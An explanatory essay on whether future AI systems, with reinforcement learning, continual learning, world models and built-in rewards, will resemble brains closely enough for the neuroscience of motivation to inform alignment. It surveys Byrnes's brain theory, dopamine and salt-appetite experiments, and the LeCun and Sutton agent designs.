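# Will Future AI Become Brain-Like Enough for the Neuroscience of Motivation to Matter to Alignment?

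## What is the disanalogy objection, and how could a forecast weaken it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. The neuroscience of motivation studies how the brain produces hunger, pain, curiosity, affection and shame, and how these shape what an animal learns to do. Some researchers think alignment should borrow from it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience could make AI safer, notes that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. Most humans also come to care at least somewhat about other people. Understanding how the brain produces this concern might help engineers get something similar from a machine.

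Sceptics object that brains and current AI systems differ too much for the comparison to help. They aim this disanalogy objection mainly at large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The strength of the objection depends on how engineers make LLMs.

### How engineers make a language model

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, set to random values. In pretraining, a program feeds the network human text, and at each point the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program shifts every weight slightly in the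 direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text.

After that the network can write. A program draws a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a prediction of what a human would write directly becomes what the system writes. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has developed a theory of how the brain steers its own learning, finds this step stranger than people usually notice. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that nothing in a person works like that. Someone who predicts what a friend is about to say is predicting incoming sound, whereas to speak, her brain must send commands to her own mouth, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. Training a system to output what a human produced in the same context is called imitation learning, and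 pretraining is imitation learning on a vast scale.

Developers next adjust the pretrained network in a stage called post-training. Much of it uses reinforcement learning (RL), a form of learning by trial in which behaviour becomes more likely when it is followed by more reward than expected. In RL from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and answers of the kind they prefer earn more reward. In a variant, another AI system does the judging. Since about 2024 developers have relied more on rewards that a program can check automatically, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. They then release the model with its weights frozen, so conversations don't change them. The model can still adapt to the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning.

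Byrnes attributes about 99% of a model's competence to pretraining, and illustrates the claim with numbers that he admits are partly invented. In his example, a prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights would produce a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained network with probability 0.1%, the same network after RL from feedback with 1%, and after RL on checkable rewards with 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining covers 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95%. This share depends heavily on the choice of scale, since post-training also raises the success rate three hundredfold, which would matter to anyone who wanted the proof. Byrnes also allowed that his rule of thumb might fail if developers scaled up RL on checkable rewards. A commenter on his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence)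 objected that RL was already taking a growing share of training and that he should be less certain.

### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

- The relevance premise: the neuroscience of motivation can guide alignment only where an AI system shares the mechanisms that produce motivation in brains.
- The difference premise: language models do not share those mechanisms.
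- The conclusion: the neuroscience of motivation has little to offer the alignment of language models.

Different writers accept different parts of the objection. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that transformers, the network design behind language models, bear "very little resemblance" to anything he expects to find in the brain. This supports the difference premise only loosely, because Zador was talking about network design, and a system could in principle have unbrainlike wiring and quite brainlike motivation. How the systems are trained is better evidence. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, calls language models and RL agents "profoundly different algorithm classes" and warns against extrapolating from one to the other. Byrnes is one of the firmest defenders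 of the difference premise, but he is also among those who most want alignment researchers to study the brain.

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects the difference premise. He writes in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that human values form through principles not very different from those of current deep learning. Pope is a leading proponent of shard theory, which stresses what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime (Filan, 2023). If he is right, the objection already fails for today's models, so no forecast is needed to weaken it.

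The disagreement is about which similarities matter. Brains and language models both learn by prediction and from reward, but they differ in how learning turns into action. Byrnes points out that humans imitate one another selectively: a teenager is more likely to try skateboarding if his hero takes it up, and less likely if someone he despises does. Whether people imitate something therefore depends on what they want, whereas a pretrained network reproduces a pattern regardless of who produced it. This seems a serious difference for anyone interested in motivation, because it affects how knowledge leads to action, although it shrinks as more of the training uses reward.

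The relevance premise has critics too. A survey by Mineault and colleagues lists several ways neuroscience could make AI safer that require no shared motivation, including using neuroscientists' methods to interpret artificial networks and copying the robustness of biological senses. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter by one of the survey's co-authors, gives an example. An image classifier correctly labels a photograph of his dog as a chihuahua, but labels the dog a microwave when given a copy with added noise too faint for a person to see. If researchers understood why brains resist such tricks, they could build the same resistance into present systems. Zador also co-wrote the survey, so he evidently still thinks neuroscience can help with safety, despite his low opinion of the transformer as a model of the brain.

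These cases refute a broad version of the objection, that all of neuroscience is irrelevant. They don't refute the narrower version, because work on interpretability and robust vision doesn't show an engineer how to make a system care about people. The item on the list that comes closest is inferring the brain's reward functions, but this is useful mainly to someone building a system that can incorporate them.

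### Where the forecast enters

The difference premise describes present systems, but alignment also has to work for later ones, and the worst harms that alignment researchers fear would come from agents considerably more capable than today's. Even if the objection is right about current models, a forecast can therefore make it much less important. If the field moves to agents that learn mainly from reward, keep learning during use, plan with learned models of the world and have built-in reward systems, the difference premise will be false of those agents.

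Byrnes forecasts a paradigm change larger than the one that took language processing from recurrent networks to transformers, and he expects it to produce systems that use the brain's main algorithmic tricks. He knows that few of his colleagues agree. In the companion essay, *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses, without survey data, that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. The mechanisms might also arrive less dramatically, through additions to language models, and the route matters little to the objection as long as future systems have them.

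An essay in the magazine Asterisk praises Byrnes's theory and calls for neuroscientists to test it, but makes clear that its relevance to AI safety depends on the forecast. Many AI researchers think that a large enough language model could store so much knowledge, and predict so well, that it would need neither continual learning nor an explicit world model. If they are right, the essay concedes, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. If AI development instead settles on a design like the brain's, we may be able to learn something from the brain. Even then, the essay cautions, a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to steering a superintelligence.

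That caution is needed because the relevance premise makes shared mechanisms a necessary condition for neuroscience to be useful, not a sufficient one. The forecast, if true, would meet that condition without showing that the neuroscience was useful. Someone who relies on the forecast also needs to argue that the shared mechanisms are the ones neuroscientists understand, and that their findings hold in a machine with a different body and upbringing.

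### The four features

Every recent language model has had some RL, so "reinforcement learning at the core" has to mean that reward, rather than imitation of human text, accounts for most of what the system can do and tends to do. Byrnes draws this line fairly sharply with a thought experiment about the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward a learner receives at each moment. If the reward function were zero everywhere, MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, would emit random outputs forever, whereas a pretrained language model writes fluent prose without having received any reward.

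This feature bears on motivation most directly. Explaining why a system like MuZero did something leads back to its history of reward, and neuroscientists have studied reward in animals in some detail. The Asterisk essayist recalls one result that encouraged the comparison. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it had predicted.

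Continual learning is learning that goes on during use and lastingly changes what a system knows and can do. An agent that learns this way can acquire new goals after its makers have finished testing it. Tests of a frozen model examine the same weights that users will get, but Byrnes asks whether engineers would have to keep pausing a continual learner to re-examine its changing desires. Brains face a version of this problem and mostly manage it, because innate drives keep some influence over concepts learned after birth. The Asterisk essay gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. No instinct can contain the concept "scientist", yet the shame is as strong as an innate reaction. Alignment researchers working on continual learners might want to know how the brain does this.

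A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. Using one to evaluate actions before taking them is called model-based RL. An agent that does this can want a future it has only imagined, and so try actions it has never taken before. But a world model doesn't give an agent any wants by itself. Byrnes illustrates this with an onlooker who sees a man standing in a queue and learns that people who stand there get ice cream. This knowledge moves her to join only if she already likes ice cream or already cares about doing what others do. A better world model makes an agent more effective at getting whatever it wants.

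The remaining feature is a built-in reward system, a reward function that belongs to the agent and keeps operating while it lives and acts, as hunger and pain do. In the standard language-model recipe, the reward belongs to the training process, and the released model runs without it. Byrnes describes the built-in version as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they like, and he thinks nobody yet knows what to put there to make the agent care whether people live or die. The neuroscience of motivation would make its most specific contribution here, since evolution filled the corresponding slot in humans with something that produces friendship and guilt as well as appetite. Adam Marblestone, who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, discussed the same theme in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*,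 whose headline summary attributes the brain's "secret sauce" to its reward functions, not its architecture.

An AI system can have some brain-like features without the others. As the Asterisk essayist notes, engineers already use model-based RL in game playing and robotics, in systems that stop learning when training ends and have nothing resembling human drives. Research on human affection applies very little to a chess program, even one that plans ten moves ahead.

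### What "brain-like" means here

People call AI "brain-like" or "human-like" for different reasons. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, places research on three separate dimensions: human-like behaviour, neural plausibility (how closely its algorithms, representations or architecture match a brain's) and success at engineering problems. She treats each as a matter of degree and mainly warns that progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. Superhuman chess programs succeed as engineering, but they do not play like people and have taught neuroscientists little. Convolutional networks, an image-recognition design inspired by studies of the visual cortex, predict neural activity in the monkey visual system rather well, yet noise that no human would notice can make them misclassify a picture.

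By this rubric, a language model scores high on human-like behaviour, at least in conversation, but low on plausibility as a model of how brains come to act. MuZero's scores are nearly the reverse, because it doesn't behave like a person but does learn from reward and plan with a learned model. The forecast is about similarity in how a system learns and plans, so a chatbot that talks convincingly about its feelings does not help fulfil it.

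Brain-like AI, in the sense the forecast needs, also doesn't require brain-like hardware and can run on ordinary chips. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study a brain, which Mineault and colleagues apply to AI safety: the computational level (what problem the system solves), the algorithmic level (what procedure and representations it uses) and the implementation level (what it is physically made of). Brain-like AI resembles the brain on the first two levels, because the learning procedure is algorithmic and Mineault and colleagues class the choice of what to reward as computational. Byrnes rules out several things that readers tend to imagine, including networks of artificial spiking neurons and whole-brain emulation, and adds that such an AI need not have human-like drives. An agent could therefore closely match the brain's learning algorithm and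 have a reward function that no animal ever had.

The forecast therefore depends on the answers to three questions. Are AI systems acquiring the four features? Will the features appear together in the general-purpose agents whose failure would do the most damage, or stay scattered among game-playing systems, robots and laboratory prototypes? If such agents do appear, with reward functions written by engineers rather than shaped by evolution, would the shared algorithm be enough for findings about human and animal motivation to apply to them?

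## How would a brain-like agent work?

Byrnes has a theory of the human brain that describes in some detail how the four features could fit together in one agent. Much of the theory is hypothesis, but it gives the forecast a specific picture of what engineers might build, and two prominent AI researchers have proposed designs that partly resemble it.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the regions of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. A region that learns from scratch produces useless output at first and becomes useful through experience within the animal's lifetime. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he estimates that such regions, which include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, fill more than 90% of the human brain. He calls them the learning subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and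 brainstem, the steering subsystem, and holds that its circuits come mostly from the genome. He describes these circuits as a long collection of specific rules, such as which muscles to contract in order to vomit, when to raise goosebumps and how to change the body when food runs short.

On this account, the genome still supplies the cortex's learning algorithms and overall wiring plan, but the strengths of individual connections start out random, like the weights of a language model before pretraining.

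The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem. Human and squirrel cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, yet people learn to pursue status and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Byrnes attributes the difference mainly to reward, because the brainstem rewards different things in each species. He admits that this is a simplification. Similarly, a single machine-learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the reward and data engineers give it.

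Each subsystem has its own senses, and Byrnes explains why. A dark patch expanding overhead often means a diving bird, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run when they see one. The genome can't attach that circuit to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will come to represent a bird. The brainstem therefore needs its own visual system, the superior colliculus, whose wiring the genome can specify. By the same reasoning, no instinct can contain the concept "scientist", so the main difficulty for the theory is explaining how a blunder in front of one can cause shame.

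### From a thought to an action

Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls thought assessors, bridge this gap. Each one predicts a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as salivation, goosebumps, nausea or crying. One predicts valence, Byrnes's term for how attractive or unattractive a thought is overall. Suppose a man remembers that there is candy on a shelf across the room. On Byrnes's account, four things then happen.

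1. His cortex produces a thought that combines an action with its expected result: walking to the shelf and getting the candy. The expected result comes from his world model.
2. The thought assessors turn this thought into predictions. The one for salivation predicts salivation, and the one for valence predicts something good.
3. His steering subsystem combines the predictions with information from its own senses and from the body, and issues an actual valence. If it is positive, he gets up. If it is negative, the thought fades and his cortex produces another.
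4. He eats the candy, and signals from his tongue reach the brainstem directly. Any assessor that predicted wrongly adjusts, and his world model adjusts too if the shelf turned out to be empty.

An assessor learns to respond to a concept by trial and error. As the Asterisk essay explains, it may start with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem, keep the connections that help it predict its signal, and weaken the others. The salivation assessor thus comes to respond to the neurons that represent candy, although the brainstem contains no concept of candy.

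In reinforcement learning terms, the valence assessor is a critic, or value function. Byrnes thinks it takes up perhaps 20% of the rodent brain's extended striatum, the group of structures where he places the assessors, and that hundreds of other assessors share a much smaller area. In *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, he likened the safety-relevant parts of a brain-like system to "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning with a multi-dimensional value function". In an actor-critic system, one component chooses actions while another estimates how well things are going. The value function has many dimensions here because the agent predicts nausea and goosebumps as well as overall success.

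The Asterisk essay describes several findings that fit the theory. A 2023 study in *Nature* found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution built specific rules into those regions and left the cortex to learn. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the tutor's song that the bird remembers, so the brain can generate reward by comparing its own performance with something it has learned. These findings make a rich internal teacher plausible, but they don't show that thought assessors exist in the form Byrnes describes, and the essayist says the theory's details are far from validated.

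### How prediction errors teach

The best-known rule for learning values from reward is temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s. At each moment the learner calculates a reward prediction error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the agent's previous situation and s′ is its current one. V is the value function, r is the reward the agent just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The error is positive when things turn out better than predicted. The agent then adds a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate, to its old estimate V(s).

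Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, and a drop of juice follows. The juice is a reward of r = 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1 for simplicity. Nothing follows the juice, so V(s′) is 0 when the juice arrives. On the first trial, the light has a value of 0, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the experimenter withholds the juice, and the error is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

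The light also produces a positive prediction error when it appears. The animal expected nothing in particular the moment before, so the error is proportional to the value the light has acquired.

| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error when the light appears | Error when juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, juice arrives | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2, juice arrives | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
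| 3, no juice | 0.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

With more training, the error at the juice would shrink towards 0 and the error at the light would grow towards 1. The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz found this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at about the time the juice was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the parallel with temporal-difference learning in a 1997 paper, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. This parallel remains the strongest evidence that brains and artificial RL agents share a mechanism.

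Byrnes thinks the brain has its own version of this rule, which lets motivation spread to activities that no innate circuit rewards. He imagines someone whose crush will date them only if they find a job. Two months later, this person is spell-checking a cover letter. Spell-checking has no innate appeal, but the value of the imagined romance has spread back to it through the steps between. Spell-checking doesn't make the person blush or their heart race, though. Byrnes infers that valence predictions reach far into the future, while predictions of bodily reactions mostly reach only seconds ahead.

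### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Temporal-difference learning changes the value of a cue only through experience with the cue and what follows it. An experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) suggests that animals can also change a cue's value without new experience of either.

Twelve rats learned that whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube would squirt salt water into their mouths. The water was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

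One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the signals of severe sodium deficiency, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any salt water. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although strong salt had always tasted unpleasant to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. When their sodium levels returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, again without tasting the strong solution in between.

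The rats behaved like an agent that remembers the lever predicts a salty taste and works out how good that taste would be for its body now. This requires both a learned model and a built-in drive. An agent that relied only on learned values would have avoided the lever until it had tasted salt in its new state and found it good. A world model alone would not have been enough if the agent had used it to look up how pleasant the outcome had been before, since every memory of the outcome was bad.

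Robinson and Berridge describe the calculation with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). It adds log κ to the learned reward, where κ represents the state of the body. When κ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the learned reward is unchanged. In an invented example, the salt lever has a learned reward of −1 and salt hunger raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the lever's value rises to about +2. Multiplying the reward by κ could not make the value positive, because κ is positive and a negative reward would stay negative however strong the appetite.

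Other experiments support the result. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) gave rats salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. Sodium-deprived rats later preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the researchers reversed the rats' deprivation, the preferences reversed too. Recordings described in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* link the effect to dopamine. In normal rats, a salty taste lowered the activity of dopamine neurons below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than the researchers had seen for sugar.

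A brain-like agent could still use reinforcement learning (RL). A 2023 modelling paper, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, models how taste and bodily need interact by adding a drive function to an ordinary RL agent. This function tracks how far the body is from its ideal state, so the reward depends on the body as well as on external events.

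The rats' flexibility has limits, which Byrnes discusses in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). In an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later tested them thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Unlike the salt-deprived rats, these animals apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water was good when they were thirsty.

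Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. The salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew, eight seconds after it had appeared, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Predictions of bodily reactions would still be strong in the first case but would have faded in the second. Balleine noticed something that supports this explanation. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it eagerly when full, but did not then open the flap. Opening the flap came close enough to the food for the body's current state to affect the rats' behaviour.

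Even so, Byrnes is unsure of his reading of the salt result. The rats may occasionally have run slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, and the ordinary values they learned then might have generalised to the lever. He thinks this is less likely, but if so, the experiment could be explained without an innate salt circuit.

### Two engineering blueprints

Some AI researchers have arrived at a similar combination of parts by thinking about engineering. In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed such a design but did not describe a finished system. It has a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a world model that predicts the results of actions, an actor that proposes actions, and a cost module that scores the predicted results. To plan, the agent imagines a sequence of actions,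 adds up the predicted cost, changes the sequence to lower the cost, and repeats. It then carries out the first action or two, observes the world again and replans. For routine tasks, it can skip planning and act on trained reflexes.

The cost module has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic. Engineers write the intrinsic cost by hand, and learning can't alter it. It plays the role of pain, hunger or curiosity. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The two parts fairly closely resemble a steering subsystem and its valence assessor, and the Asterisk essayist also sees substantial overlap between LeCun's and Byrnes's views. LeCun gives reinforcement learning a smaller role than Byrnes does. His agent learns mostly by predicting its observations and chooses actions mainly by searching with its world model, so it needs far less trial and error.

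Sutton's design grew out of *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), which sets out a research plan for the following five to ten years. Oak is the eleventh of the plan's twelve steps, and Sutton has since presented it more fully as the OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as "walk until you reach the door".

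OaK's agent builds up its abilities in a cycle. Suppose a robot's perception picks out doors as a feature of its surroundings. The agent sets itself the subtask of reaching a door, learns an option that achieves it, and learns a model of the option that predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. It can now plan in large steps, from door to door, without working through every movement of its wheels. Features that prove useful in planning guide the search for new ones, and the cycle repeats with more abstract subtasks. The agent does all of this while it is in use. Sutton wants designers to build in as little knowledge of any particular world as possible. He acknowledges that the plan needs neural networks that learn continually and reliably, which researchers don't yet know how to build.

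Sutton and Byrnes differ greatly on drives. Sutton's OaK specifies the learner in detail and represents the agent's entire purpose as a single reward number. Byrnes thinks evolution put an enormous amount of detail into the reward function, and he and others disagree sharply about what engineers should put there.

The table compares the brain and the two blueprints with a typical LLM agent of 2026, meaning a language model that a program runs repeatedly so it can use tools such as a web browser.

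| Feature | Brain (on Byrnes's account) | LeCun's 2022 blueprint | Sutton's OaK | Typical LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning at the core | Yes, with many training signals besides reward | Limited; most knowledge comes from predicting observations | Yes | Partly; imitation of human text comes first and RL then adjusts it |
| Continual learning | Yes | Possible, but the design does not depend on it | Yes, in every component | No; weights stay frozen in use, though the model adapts in context |
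| Planning with a world model | Yes | Yes, as the main way of choosing actions | Yes, with models of options | No separate world model; it plans by writing out steps |
| Built-in reward system | Yes, innate and dependent on bodily state | Yes, a fixed intrinsic cost | Yes, a single reward number | No; reward belongs to training |

### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives what Byrnes calls a caricatured summary of who agrees with his hypothesis about the cortex. He counts Randall O'Reilly as an explicit supporter. O'Reilly is a computational neuroscientist in the connectionist tradition, which explains thought as the result of learning in networks of simple units. Byrnes also expects Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both work on brain-inspired AI, to accept most of the hypothesis. He places most evolutionary psychologists, including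 Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, on the other side, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who models the mind with probabilistic programs. Tooby and Cosmides think natural selection gave the mind many specialised mechanisms for problems that our ancestors faced repeatedly. Tenenbaum has argued that infants start with rough built-in expectations about objects and other people, which would help explain how children learn so much from so few examples.

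An experiment on ferrets seems to favour Byrnes. Neuroscientists redirected visual signals into the auditory pathway of newborn ferrets, and the auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as visual cortex does. This would be surprising if evolution had built that patch of cortex specifically for sound. But the rewired cortex did not process visual signals as well as a normal visual cortex, so evolution may still have adapted each region to its usual task. The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson argued in 1991 that newborn babies' interest in faces comes from a mechanism below the cortex, rather than from innate knowledge in the cortex. O'Reilly cites their work in support of the view that the cortex learns from scratch.

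Supporters can also point to a simulated cortex of spiking neurons that learned a wide range of tasks with a single learning mechanism, as reported in a 2026 paper on *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, the website for O'Reilly's modelling work. The paper argues that no other current theory adequately explains cortical learning, a conclusion it calls deliberately provocative. Simulations show that such a cortex could work, but not whether the real cortex learns this way.

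On an intermediate view, evolution acted as a kind of pretraining, and the cortex starts life with useful abilities that experience then refines. Byrnes rejects this view too. If it were right, though, brains would be a little more like language models, since both would already have useful abilities when reward-driven learning began. That would weaken the disanalogy objection's premise that the two differ, even if AI did not change.

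### Does the brain run reinforcement learning?

Some neuroscientists dispute that dopamine drives learning. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence, added a new experiment on animals whose dopamine they had depleted, and concluded that dopamine causes neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it. They proposed that dopamine gives cues "incentive salience", the pull that makes an animal want something, which the salt experiment later seemed to demonstrate. If they are right, the recordings of dopamine neurons may match the prediction-error formula without revealing how the animal learns.

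The neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav goes further, claiming that "RL is probably over" and that the brain may not represent goals explicitly, according to Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), a report on one of his talks. His reason is that existing models of motivation do well on constrained laboratory tasks but badly on ordinary behaviour, such as driving while adjusting the radio and talking to a child in the back seat. This is a fair complaint about the models, but it counts less against Byrnes, who says that the brain runs a variant of model-based RL that nobody has invented yet, and who doubts that the textbook split between model-based and model-free learning is much use for understanding rats. Byrnes's theory is also harder to refute, though, because it depends on an algorithm nobody has written down, and that should lower confidence in it somewhat.

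### What the forecast loses if Byrnes is wrong

If Byrnes is wrong about the cortex, the error would weaken his timetable most. He expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come sooner or later, partly because he thinks engineers need to reproduce only a learning algorithm and a few simple drives, and the AI would learn the rest from experience. If the cortex depends on a large stock of innate knowledge, engineers would have to copy that too or find a substitute. The forecast that AI will acquire the four features would still stand, because Sutton and LeCun want most of them for engineering reasons and neither relies on Byrnes's account of the brain.

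An error about thought assessors would reduce the forecast's usefulness more than its accuracy. People's innate drives attach to concepts they learn, so some mechanism must connect them, but alignment researchers would lose their most specific proposal for how to copy that mechanism.

The objection would be strengthened most if the brain didn't run anything like reinforcement learning. Agents that learn continually from reward and plan with world models might still arrive on schedule and in large numbers, but they would be more like MuZero than like people. The difference premise would then be as true of them as of language models.

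## Has AI been moving towards the brain or away from it?

AI researchers took up some brain-like methods, largely gave them up around 2020 in favour of language models, and have since brought a few back. This makes the forecast that AI will become brain-like harder to believe than if the field had moved steadily towards the brain. The researchers' reasons for each change are better evidence about the future than the direction of the latest one.

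### The Atari agent

The match between dopamine recordings and temporal-difference learning gave AI researchers confidence more than new methods. Sutton had drawn the learning rule from psychologists' theories of animal conditioning well before anyone compared it with dopamine recordings.

The confidence lasted, though. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind and a neuroscientist by training, gave early talks with titles like "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The Asterisk essayist thinks such optimism perhaps peaked in 2013, when DeepMind presented an agent that learned to play Atari video games. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and nobody told it the rules. A neural network estimated how much future score each joystick action would bring, and the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate. It learned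 from a version of the prediction error in the previous section:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated future score from taking action a on screen s. The reward r is the change in score, s′ is the next screen, and "max" picks the best action available there.

The agent saved each moment (the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen) in a large memory, and at every step it trained on a small random sample of them. Successive screens in a video game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order tends to adjust to the current stretch of play and lose what it learned earlier. Random sampling prevents much of this, and the memory lets the agent learn from each experience several times. The agent beat earlier methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three.

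The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, does something similar. When a rat rests after running along a track, some of its hippocampal neurons fire again in the same order as during the run. The Asterisk essayist calls the Atari agent partly a digital echo of this replay. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used replay in the early 1990s to help programs learn more from limited experience, and DeepMind's researchers justified it in 2013 on statistical grounds like those above. So even the most celebrated example of AI borrowing from the brain had an engineering justification.

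### The bitter lesson

By about 2020 many AI researchers had accepted a different view, which Sutton had set out in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers had made the same mistake repeatedly over seventy years. They built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, until a general method that could use more computing power overtook them. In chess, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human grasp of the game. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advised researchers to rely on search and learning, because both improve as computation gets cheaper.

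The lesson counts against much brain-inspired AI, because an engineer who copies a circuit from the cortex into a program is also building in human understanding, in this case neuroscientists' still poor understanding of the brain. But Sutton said in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that researchers need "fancy algorithms" and should choose ones that scale with computation rather than with human input. He thinks prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, but that they have in practice because researchers who were fond of existing knowledge tended to neglect learning.

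Language models seemed to prove him right. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, owes little to neuroscience. The recurrent networks it replaced read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary, as a human listener presumably does. A transformer lets each token draw information directly from every earlier token. During training it can process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

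Researchers at OpenAI then measured how the transformer's prediction penalty fell as they scaled it up. In their 2020 results the penalty L followed a simple law in the amount of computation C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Using ten times the computation multiplies the penalty by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%. Using a thousand times the computation lowers it by about 29%. These modest falls in the penalty brought large gains in what the models could do. Companies could also use the law to estimate roughly how much better a bigger model would be before paying for it, while neuroscience offered investors no comparable estimate.

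GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had none of the four features.

### Sutton against the language models

Sutton now uses his lesson as an argument against language models too. He told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example of it. They turned vast computation into ability because the internet held so much text to learn from. But that text comes from people and is limited, so a method that depends on it will eventually run short. On this view, researchers who use pretraining are relying on human knowledge, as the chess programmers did, but on a much larger scale.

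Sonya Huang, a partner at Sequoia who interviewed Sutton, asked whether companies could escape the limit by generating synthetic data. Sutton called that "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, explained that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good, so the method still depends on human experts. For example, generating the right data to teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, would first require people who understood the problem, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them.

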